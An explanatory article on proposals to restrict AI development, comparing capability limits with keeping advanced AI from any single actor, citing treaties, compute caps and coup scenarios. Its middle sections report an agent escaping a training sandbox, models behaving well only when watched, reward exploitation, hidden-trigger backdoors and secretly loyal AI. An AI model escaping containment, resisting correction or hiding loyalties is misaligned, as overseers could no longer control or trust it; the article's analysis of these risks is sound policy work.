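# Restricting AI development: limiting what systems can do or keeping capability out of any single actor's hands

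## Two aims of restricting AI and the options for each

Proposals to restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI) have two aims. Some would limit how capable AI systems may become, whoever builds them. Others would stop any one company, state or faction from holding the most capable systems alone. A person can support one aim or both, and a measure that serves one can work against the other.

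In this debate, capability means what a system can do, as distinct from what people use it for or who owns it. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks.

### How developers build frontier models

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Developers set those numbers by training. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process runs over trillions of pieces of text. Developers track its progress with the pretraining loss, an average penalty for bad predictions, where lower is better. Perplexity expresses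 the same quantity on another scale (the loss is its logarithm). A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks such as writing a mathematical proof or a piece of software, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage can add a great deal of ability without making the model better at predicting text, so a limit defined only in terms of pretraining could miss it.

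All of this takes compute, the computing work of training or running a model. Engineers measure it in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter for each piece of text, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion pieces of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the finished model also takes compute, and a developer with more compute can run more copies or let each copy work longer on a problem.

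Compute attracts regulators because it depends on physical things. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, calls compute a significant source of leverage because frontier research, training and use all rely on large amounts of it from one very specific supply chain. Regulators can therefore use a compute cap, a legal maximum on the compute that anyone may use in training, as a substitute for a limit on capability. The substitute is imperfect because algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, happens in people's heads and on ordinary computers, where inspectors have much more trouble finding it. Carlsmith argues that as methods improve, whatever compute has escaped the restriction becomes more potent.

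AI systems now do part of this research themselves. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the software at the leading AI companies. This trend, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, is called recursive self-improvement. By September 2026, Amodei judged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it had been driving drastically faster progress since about that summer.

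Recursive self-improvement can widen the capability gap between two developers even when the time between them stays the same. If both follow the same curve three months apart, the follower stays three months behind, but the difference in capability grows as the curve steepens. Some strategists expect even a small lead to become insurmountable once AI does most AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces this view through published statements by experts and company heads. A steep curve alone would not make a lead insurmountable. The leader would also have to improve faster than the follower can at the same stage, for example by using its better systems to design and produce more chips, or use its temporary superiority to shut the follower down.

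### Limiting the system and limiting the holder

People who want to limit the system think the danger lies in what it can do. The purest version of this view is what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine, which holds that humanity is not on track to develop ways of controlling superintelligence before someone builds it, and that a system that escapes control would probably kill or permanently disempower everyone. On this view, it makes no difference whether a democracy, a dictatorship or a charity built the system.

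People who want to limit who holds advanced AI fear that a single actor will have it alone. Their fear matches what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, which holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Proponents expect this advantage to come from weapons as well as research, with AI yielding cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation, defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and swarms of autonomous drones. Some people who accept this prediction don't want to prevent the outcome and conclude instead that their own side must build such AI first.

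The two doctrines largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but they disagree about whether people could control a superintelligence. Its operators can achieve dominance only if it obeys them, and extinction follows if it does not. A perfectly obedient superintelligence in the hands of one general would reassure someone who fears only loss of control, but it would be the worst case for someone who fears tyranny. Their reactions would be reversed if there were ten rival superintelligences that nobody could control. Many experts give some weight to both possibilities, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge, so they have reason to care about both kinds of limit.

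Deliberate misuse complicates the division between the two aims. A model that can help its user make a biological weapon is dangerous because of what it can do, so the risk falls under limiting what systems can do. But unlike loss of control, the risk grows with every additional person who has unrestricted use of the model. Reducing it is therefore a reason to give fewer people access, which conflicts with spreading capability more widely so that no single actor holds it alone.

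Many others expect neither extinction nor conquest. Amadori and colleagues group these views as the replacement doctrine, which holds that AI will take over some or most human tasks without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. Its adherents have little reason to want a limit on AI capability, although some worry about extreme concentration of power, in which a small group gains control that others can no longer check or reverse.

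Because the aims are independent, they make four combinations.

| | One project at the frontier | No single project at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on capability | One exempt project works above the line and everyone else stays below it | The same line binds everyone |
| No ceiling | One national project builds as far as it can, ahead of all rivals | Many developers compete and none has to stop |

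*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a global moratorium that would make it illegal to train models above a set amount of compute, except at a single secure facility. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the tasks humans do.) To enforce the moratorium, the consortium's members would have to track advanced chips, which in 2023 most companies anywhere could buy without anyone recording where the chips went. *Taking control* (2023) supports the same consortium on the grounds that a project without competitors can take the time to learn how to control its systems. However, such a project would create a new concentration of capability. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which treats a global project as one possible way out of a restriction, concedes that a successful one could become powerful compared with any single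 member state.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a limit on AI capabilities that applies to everyone. A coalition of countries would restrict research, including its own, that leads to more capable general models, but would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous.

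The case for a single national project without a ceiling on capability comes from the dominance doctrine, which holds that if someone is going to have a decisive advantage, it should be one's own country. Some writers quoted by Amadori and colleagues want a US-led coalition to win the race and then use its position to bring China and others into a non-proliferation agreement. Under this plan, restrictions would follow the coalition's win, and the coalition would set their terms.

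Having many competing developers and no limit on what their systems can do is close to how the industry developed. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* defends the distribution of power that this arrangement is supposed to bring. It says that the company does not want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals" and that a safer future is one in which many can take part. It also requires that powerful systems stay under human control, so it does not argue for building without conditions.

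### Options for limiting systems

Four measures act on capability directly. A halt stops progress at the frontier for a fixed period or until governments lift it, which Carlsmith calls "red-lighting". A capability ceiling sets a level that no one may exceed, permanently or until a stated condition is met. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts one version, a moratorium on training above a set amount of compute. Pacing limits how fast capability grows without fixing a final level. Amodei, who proposes it, says it does not mean halting training or technical progress. A gate lets developers move to the next level once they have shown adequate safeguards for it, which Carlsmith calls "green-lighting".

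The options differ in how they constrain C(t), the capability of the best model in the world at time t. A ceiling requires C(t) ≤ K for some fixed level K. Pacing requires that C grow no faster than some rate r, and a halt is the case r = 0. A gate sets a series of levels K₁ < K₂ < K₃, each of which stays in force until the safeguards for the next level exist. A ceiling with a condition attached is a gate with one level, and a gate whose conditions nobody can meet is in effect a permanent ceiling. This notation assumes a measure of capability that all parties accept, and none exists yet.

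The measures also need different institutions. Under a halt, inspectors only need to establish that nobody is going further, whereas a gate requires somebody to judge whether a particular system is safe enough to justify building the next one. Carlsmith doubts that an international body could make that judgment unless the participating nations shared algorithms and other secrets. But he adds that an imperfectly enforced halt soon raises the same questions about safety research and approval, because the delay is only temporary.

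Companies have accepted the idea of a gate in general terms. In *Our principles*, OpenAI foresees periods when it would work with governments and other developers to make sure they had solved serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That sentence doesn't specify who decides when the problems are solved.

### Options for limiting holders

Licensing makes it illegal to train or release a model above some threshold without a government's permission. It can limit what systems do if approval depends on test results, or limit who holds capability if approval depends on ownership or the applicant's market share. Export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips, or of the machines that make them, to particular countries. Amodei wants the United States to keep these controls while it seeks a safety agreement with China (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

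Under joint custody, several parties hold the most capable systems together and none can use them alone. An international consortium could work this way, but only if its rules gave each member a real veto. If the director or host government of a shared laboratory can act without the others, a single actor still controls the capability. Wide release instead gives everyone the capability. Its strongest form is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and which nobody can recall. Selling access to a model spreads its benefits but not control over it, since a company can serve a billion customers while keeping the parameters and the power to cut anyone off.

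Of these measures, wide release increases the number of actors who hold a capability, while export controls and strict licences reduce it, perhaps to keep a dangerous capability from a hostile state or a careless company. If taken far enough, these restrictions could leave only one actor at the frontier, which joint custody is meant to prevent.

### The defector problem

Any of these restrictions can give the advantage to a defector, meaning an actor that ignores the restriction. There are two kinds of defector.

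An outsider never joins the restriction, and because everyone knows this, the members can plan for it. They can offer it something for joining, deny it chips, or hold back only as far as their own lead permits. When the heads of American laboratories called for a slower pace in September 2026, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, and others in Silicon Valley objected that slowing down lets outsiders, in this case adversaries without the same qualms, catch up (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The problem also arises between companies in one country. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

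A cheat joins an agreement and then secretly breaks its rules. The other members keep restricting their own development because they believe everyone else is doing the same, so they may discover the breach too late to respond. Verification protects them by letting each party check that the others comply. The 2025 draft agreement against premature superintelligence illustrates how far such measures might have to go. It would treat novel AI methods or algorithms as evidence of forbidden research, and countries could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project heading for superintelligence.

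A limit on what AI systems can do may leave capability in a single actor's hands if one actor breaks it. When everyone else stops at the capability ceiling, the defector becomes the only holder of what lies above it, and the better the others comply, the longer its lead. Believers in the extinction doctrine reply that the defector would gain nothing because it could not control what it had built, but this deters only a defector who believes it.

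Actors can also evade limits on who holds AI capability. A partner in joint custody may copy the shared model, and a smuggler may get chips past export controls. If a rule requires wide release, a developer could publish its second-best model and keep the best one private.

### From the pause letter to the laboratories' own proposals

Public debate about these measures grew rapidly after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The letter, which drew 31,810 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. To address the risk that some laboratories would defect, it said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should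 impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would enforce. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute said it was not asking for an end to AI research in general or to the use of systems already on the market. The letter was mainly about what systems could do, but it also objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a concern about who controls the technology.

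The laboratories did not pause. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Proposals for treaties and consortia followed within the year. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement, now with 134,015 signatories, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. In July 2026 the 1,171 industry signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. On 12 September, Berkowitz reported, Amodei, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement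 on safety* (2026) listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Donald Trump. By the end of the month Trump and six AI companies had signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as voluntary. On 30 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up.

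## The case for limiting what AI systems can do

The argument for a capability limit starts from the claim that systems far beyond human ability may escape human control. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, including the companies and governments that might build them. Learning how will take time, so nobody should build them until that work is done. A person can accept that everyone ought to wait and still doubt that anyone could enforce a limit.

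### Control of systems beyond human ability

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, describe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* two ways a superintelligence could cause human extinction. It might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a competing system. Or it might destroy what people need to survive while pursuing a goal that doesn't include keeping them alive. By the time anyone noticed, the system would be better than its makers at predicting and blocking their attempts to correct it.

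AI companies now train general models to work as agents, which take long series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. This weakens a sceptic's objection that skill at a task doesn't bring goals with it. Chess programs have beaten every human for decades and threaten nobody, but they act only on a chessboard. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after one such agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The escape was far less serious than losing control of a superintelligence, but it shows an agent getting past barriers its developer had built.

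The sceptic's point still affects what a limit should cover. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would give up only systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and build "tool AI" instead. Carlsmith thinks this would lose more of AI's benefits than Aguirre hopes, but agrees that narrower or less autonomous systems could provide many of them.

The argument requires only that loss of control be a serious possibility. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These opinions can't establish the probability of an event without precedent. Scher and colleagues reply that a 10% chance would be intolerable in any other field, and that nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against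 accidents hundreds of times less likely. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million can reasonably reject the argument.

### Safety methods and who would use them

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Training sets a model's parameters automatically. Researchers can identify what some parameters respond to, but they can't reliably explain why a model made a particular choice or predict what it would do in unfamiliar circumstances. Scher and colleagues point to failures on easier problems: users can still find jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce what its developer tried to prevent, and models sometimes earn high scores by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it.

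Some people in the industry share this assessment. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026). A Chinese translation, 华侨网's *很不幸，我们造出了“异星心智”* (2026), quotes him as writing that no laboratory, including OpenAI, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding responsibly at full speed for long.

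Correcting faults as they are found, much as engineers did to make aircraft safe, works only while people can see the faults and survive them. An optimist might say that developers already correct AI systems this way and that current models mostly do what their users ask. But an OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models increasingly recognise when people are watching or controlling them, so tests reveal less and less about how they would behave if unconstrained. The researcher predicts that models "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". If that is right, a clean test record is weak evidence of safety. The claim could become impossible to refute, however, if good behaviour is treated as concealment and so counts as proof of danger just as bad behaviour does. Anyone who relies on the claim needs to say what other evidence would be reassuring.

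Another objection is that a careful laboratory under democratic oversight would presumably run a lower risk than a reckless one. Defenders of a limit can accept this and still argue that the risk would be too high, because there is no proven safety method for even a careful laboratory to follow. Each competitor can also believe that it is the careful one. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying that it would happen without him. The defenders' reply depends on the present state of the science, however. If one developer found a technique that cut the risk from 20% to 1% and kept it secret, it would matter a great deal who built superintelligence first.

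### The time that safety research needs

The most optimistic response to safety research's need for time is to have AI do the research. Thousands of copies of a capable model might do in months what would take human researchers decades. This was the goal of OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, and is a main focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

Scher and colleagues doubt that automating safety research would work, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones are more dangerous to build. The plan also requires either systems that are already disposed to help or a way of getting useful work from systems that aren't. Carlsmith is more hopeful and considers automated safety research extremely worthwhile. Yet he argues that the time available still matters when machines do the work, because they must finish it before the next generation of systems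 arrives.

Researchers also need AI systems to study, so a halt to all experiments would give them more time but prevent them from using much of it. Carlsmith therefore treats alignment research on real AI systems as the key purpose of restraint. On this view, a good limit would stop developers from building more capable models while letting researchers examine existing ones.

### The cost of delay

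About 60 million people die each year. If safe superintelligence would cure diseases and greatly extend life, delaying it could mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines to pull the trigger stays healthy.

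The simplest argument for accepting the risk of building superintelligence compares life expectancies. Suppose a person expects to live L₀ more years without superintelligence and L₁ with a safe one, and that an attempt to build it kills everyone with probability p. The attempt increases expected life if (1 − p)L₁ > L₀, or p < 1 − L₀/L₁. If L₀ is 40 and L₁ is 1,400, the break-even risk is about 97%. This treats a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years as a fair exchange for a 97% chance of death, which few people would accept. Bostrom's fuller models give each extra year less value than the last and account for safety progress, and he still finds that high risks are often worth accepting for people now alive.

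A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting a little longer. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, p′ the risk if it happens in a year, and m the chance that a person dies of something else in the meantime. Waiting improves that person's chance of living to see a safe superintelligence if

(1 − m)(1 − p′) > 1 − p, or equivalently p − p′ > m(1 − p′).

Whether to delay therefore depends on how fast the risk is falling. Even a very high risk gives no reason to wait if research isn't reducing it. Carlsmith uses an average death rate of 0.75% a year. If the risk from AI is about 20%, another year of delay is worthwhile for existing people when it lowers that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. He thinks safety research could easily do this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

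The answer changes if future generations count. The background danger is then that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a similar disaster ends civilisation, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% chance of this each year. The same formula now favours waiting as long as each year reduces the risk from AI by at least about 0.08 percentage points. If research had slowed to the point where it reduced that risk by only 0.3 points a year, going ahead would be better for people now alive, but further delay would be better for humanity's long-term survival. Bostrom considers only existing people. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set aside the perspective of minimising extinction risk and that an overall judgment would have to include other factors. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating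 AI and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances.

Both calculations assume that safe superintelligence would remove the background danger entirely, so they may overstate the harm of delay. Less capable AI could also save lives during the wait. But AI that helps people make biological weapons could raise the background danger while developers held back.

The dispute is also about when to stop. Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers would presumably learn the most from a pause at that point. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running, inspectors have to control its use as well as further training.

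### A draft treaty between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in November 2025 to show what a halt would require. In it, the United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the council would act by unanimous consent, so either country could block a decision. A technical body under it would monitor training and update the rules.

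Other countries would join later, either in return for security and access to AI infrastructure or under pressure from sanctions. The plan's proponents insist on worldwide coverage because they think partial halts wouldn't last. In 2025 they estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

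The draft would limit training compute. Developers could train freely up to 10²² FLOP, would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could not train above 10²⁴ FLOP. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training of a finished model, which includes reinforcement learning. These limits are low. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion pieces of text would use about six times the compute allowed by the highest threshold, and by the draft's figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used four times that amount. The limits are cautious because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system.

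Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, inspections and whistleblowers, while the technical body would track new ones from the factory.

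A compute cap alone would gradually weaken because, by one estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes about 8 × 10²⁵. A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced it about sevenfold. So the draft would also restrict research into more capable general models, more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading training across scattered computers. Some of this work could continue under supervision, and some would become illegal. The authors think research bans are normally a bad idea but defend this one as unavoidable, since progress could otherwise continue through better methods alone.

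People could keep using existing models. Narrow AI systems could still be used for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and the technical body could authorise special training runs for safety or medical purposes. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which the others could try to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their plan. The political will for it doesn't exist, and they propose starting with small steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The treaty would give up useful technology and America's lead, impose costs on industry, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create powers that a government could abuse. Because it leaves existing chips in place, a country that broke away could start building quickly.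 If the chips and the factories were destroyed, rebuilding might take that country a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues judged that option too costly.

They believed in 2025 that the restrictions would work if countries adopted them immediately, but warned that technical change could undermine them. For example, if AI could do much of the work of AI research, a halt would have to restrict how people run models as well as how they train them. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has been driving progress since the summer of 2026, AI has already begun to do that work, and the draft would need tighter controls than they first proposed.

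### OpenAI's limits relative to people

OpenAI has now endorsed part of the same argument. In *People must remain in control of the future*, their 30 November proposal, Altman and Brockman call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but they also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

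This limit changes over time. The rule amounts to C(t) ≤ H(t) + M(t), where C(t) is the capability of the best model, H(t) is human ability on the same scale, and M(t) is the permitted lead over people. The lead could increase as safety methods improve, and the whole limit could rise as people become more capable. OpenAI suggests tracking models' progress with perplexity alongside other evaluations.

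OpenAI justifies the limit by warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). People could still give orders to a well-meaning system, but they might be unable to check its reasoning, notice its mistakes or choose between the options it offered, leaving them dependent on it to tell them what their orders meant.

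A perfectly aligned system might want people to stay in charge, and might explain itself or slow down to let them, but people would have to take this on trust because, by assumption, they couldn't verify it. If OpenAI is right, solving alignment wouldn't be enough to justify removing every limit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, goes further in *AI #197* (2026), arguing that without a good plan for even an aligned superintelligence, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one.

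OpenAI leaves most of the practical questions open. It proposes that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, but Constantin notes that the company does not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that exceeded it. Faisal adds that the proposal has no timetable and no role for government. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education technology writer Stephen Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

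Downes is right that the proposal as it stands would not restrain developers, because the limit has no number and rises when they grow more confident. It would restrain them only if someone else could refuse permission. OpenAI's pause in September, which the company says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, is some evidence that it will stop after an alarming incident, but keeping to a limit when nothing has gone wrong would be harder.

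### Building the option to stop

Carlsmith's position requires less certainty than the MIRI draft does. His March 2026 essay argues that societies should at least build the brakes, meaning the ability to slow or stop AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely can still support this, since the ability is useful even if it is never used. Some opponents admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down. Carlsmith argues that their position amounts to saying "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

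Carlsmith distinguishes halting progress from approving further steps, which requires somebody to judge whether a system is safe. Within one country, he thinks this could work much like aviation safety, where a neutral regulator certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. AI companies could continue to compete without revealing their methods to one another.

Some supporters of a halt would decide later how to approve further development. Carlsmith thinks this is usually a mistake, because a halt lasting decades would be hard to maintain and governments are less likely to accept a restriction with no planned way out. He prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability over a single pause after which the race resumes. But he thinks a simple global halt might be worthwhile if the danger were extreme and anything more complicated proved unworkable.

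The inspectors and legal powers needed to slow or halt AI development have to exist before an emergency, and a government could misuse them or use them at the wrong time. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint could concentrate power, and he accepts that the available forms of restraint could do more harm than good even while a significant risk of misaligned AI remained.

### When to lift the limit

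Scher and colleagues would keep their restrictions until alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project for further development. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

Carlsmith warns against setting the standard for lifting a restriction as high as a formal proof of safety or near-total consensus. Each year of waiting carries other risks, so he would weigh the likely benefits of another year of delay against its downsides. By this reasoning, a restriction could end while some danger remained if research had stopped reducing that danger.

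Good behaviour in tests would be a poor basis for either decision if models can recognise the tests. Methods that let researchers read a model's goals from its internal workings would provide more persuasive evidence, especially if they found faults that other teams had planted in test models. The original fear would also be less justified if, for example, increasingly capable agents showed no tendency to resist correction for years, even when they had no sign of being watched.

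A limit can also stop being justified if someone breaks it. Carlsmith would consider relaxing safety standards if unapproved projects were catching up with approved ones. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may have to choose between the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence first and the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

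## The case for keeping advanced AI out of any single actor's hands

If researchers learned to make superintelligence do exactly what its operators asked, the main reason for a capability limit would disappear. But a different danger would grow, because the operators could rely on the system completely. They might use it to take over a country, or many, and nobody else would be able to remove them.

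The argument for keeping advanced AI out of any single actor's hands is that even a perfectly safe system is dangerous if one party alone commands it. Rulers depend on the cooperation of many people, who can refuse it, but obedient AI could do those people's work. A lead in AI can also be self-reinforcing, so one party may end up with much better systems than anyone who might resist.

### The people rulers depend on

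Every ruler relies on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of them refuse, the ruler loses power, regardless of the law. When Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

Rulers are held in check by their need for many people's cooperation, and AI systems that obey whoever controls them would weaken this check. They could draft the orders, watch the population and run the ministries. Replacing soldiers would take longer because it also requires drones or robots, which somebody has to build and maintain. But a ruler would benefit long before AI replaced every soldier. If a coup needed only a hundred willing people instead of ten thousand, its leaders could recruit them far more easily.

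A lead of a few months gives a developer a larger advantage when AI progress is faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. Larger training runs and better methods together multiplied the effective compute behind the best models by more than 30 each year. At that pace, a developer three months ahead has about 2.3 times the follower's effective compute. If automated research raised the annual factor to 1,000, the same lead would give the developer 5.6 times as much.

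Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, and Oliver Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubt that a lead of that size would bring control over other countries. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), they point out that a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power would require reducing the expected damage from retaliation to a tolerable level, which is technically very demanding. Someone seizing power at home faces a lower bar, because they may already command the state's weapons.

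*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated influence alone doesn't show that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one also has to explain how that influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in established democracies. It describes three mechanisms by which this could happen.

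The most overt way to seize power with AI is through singular loyalty, where a head of state replaces officials and military personnel with AI systems that answer only to that leader. Each replacement might look like an ordinary gain in efficiency. By the time the leader cancels an election or ignores a court, few of the people who could have refused to help still hold their posts.

The head of an AI project could train a system that passes every security test but is secretly loyal to its maker. If that system then helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, and an army may end up buying robots that somebody else controls. The plotters wouldn't need to compromise the whole army, since small forces have carried out successful coups when other units didn't intervene. Part of this is already possible. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a language model can behave normally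 until it meets a hidden trigger, and that standard safety training may not remove the behaviour. A loyalty that survives several generations of models and guides a complex plot would be much harder to build.

The last mechanism is exclusive access, in which a few senior people in a company or government have superhuman AI help with weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, while everyone else uses weaker systems. They could run thousands of copies of the AI at once and gradually gather enough power for a coup. The mechanisms also reinforce one another, since people with exclusive access to the best system would be in a good position to make the next one secretly loyal to them.

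Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for each mechanism. AI developers should have rules against helping with coups, train their models to follow them, and enforce them against their own executives. Auditors should look for secret loyalties, and strong security should stop insiders from altering a model after the audit. Developers should also share their most capable systems with several independent parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers so that a single hidden loyalty can't compromise all of them.

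The rule against helping with coups can be hard to apply. In a disputed election, for example, both sides may claim to be defending the constitution, and a model would have to decide whose orders were lawful. The audits are more straightforward, but they depend on tools that can find a loyalty the model's maker has tried to hide. One reason to act early is that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to abuse the most capable systems, so even a general or company head who might later support a coup has reason today to want protection against coups by others.

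An AI-enabled coup could also lead to loss of control over the AI. A participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting one would have to trust AI systems to seize power and could hardly use other people to supervise them. If the systems had goals of their own, they could keep the power for themselves.

### Development behind closed doors

A company can gain exclusive access to advanced AI without plotting to, because it uses new models internally before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that companies have a growing incentive to prolong this period. The most profitable use of a very capable model may be to automate AI research, the scarcest and most valuable labour a company has. This would give the leading company the best means of extending its lead,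 while selling the model to the public would help competitors catch up.

A company could keep its best systems to itself for months, or for as long as it used them. Outsiders would see only older products and underestimate what the company could do. Automation would also leave fewer employees able to notice and report abuse. Stix and colleagues warn that power could build up undetected in this way until it disrupted democratic institutions.

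A review of more than 20 legal texts from the United States and the European Union found that in most cases regulators could interpret the word "deploy" to include internal use. It also recommends that companies decide who may use an internal model and for what purpose, set up a board to oversee internal deployment, and tell selected government agencies what their unreleased systems can do. The disclosure matters most here because a company-appointed board may not stop the company's own leadership, but an agency that knows about the system can at least raise the alarm.

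### What counts as a single actor

Even a single company's power usually has limits, because customers can leave, employees can resign and courts can fine it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that the problems are worst where people can't understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change provider or obtain a review. By that standard, a company with two competitors may still hold unchecked power over a hospital or ministry that has built all its systems around the company's model and can't switch to another.

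Concentrating advanced AI in one actor's hands is risky even when that actor is an elected government, which has a better claim to it than any company. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Such a programme would answer to voters, at least at first, but it would put the most capable systems under a leader who already commands the armed forces. AI that is loyal to a single actor is most dangerous in that setting, because elections constrain a leader only as long as other people can enforce the result.

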